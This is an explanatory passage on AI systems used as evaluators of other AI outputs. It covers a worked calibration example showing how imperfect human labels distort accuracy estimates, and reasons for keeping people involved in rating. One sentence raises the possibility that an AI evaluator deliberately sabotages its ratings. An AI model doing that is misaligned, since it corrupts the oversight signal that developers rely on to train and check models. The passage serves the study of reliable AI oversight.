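It would also become hard to check whether the AI's confidence is well calibrated, because someone has to supply the right answers. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, the AI is right 95% of the time, the people who check it are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. They will agree with the AI 77% of the time, so a developer who treats the human labels as correct will estimate the AI's accuracy at 77%. When they disagree, the AI will be right 83% of the time. Jain and colleagues expect this difficulty to grow as AI evaluators approach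 the level of the experts who supply the reference labels.

Researchers give other reasons to keep people involved. An AI evaluator might deliberately sabotage its ratings, and a policy trained on ratings from both people and an AI can't succeed by exploiting the weaknesses of only one. People also remain the authority on their own preferences, which change over time and which an AI may not predict well in new situations.

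But that authority belongs to the group as a whole, so a developer who wants people to set the standard for an AI evaluator needs many people to judge each item, at least in the sample used to test the evaluator.
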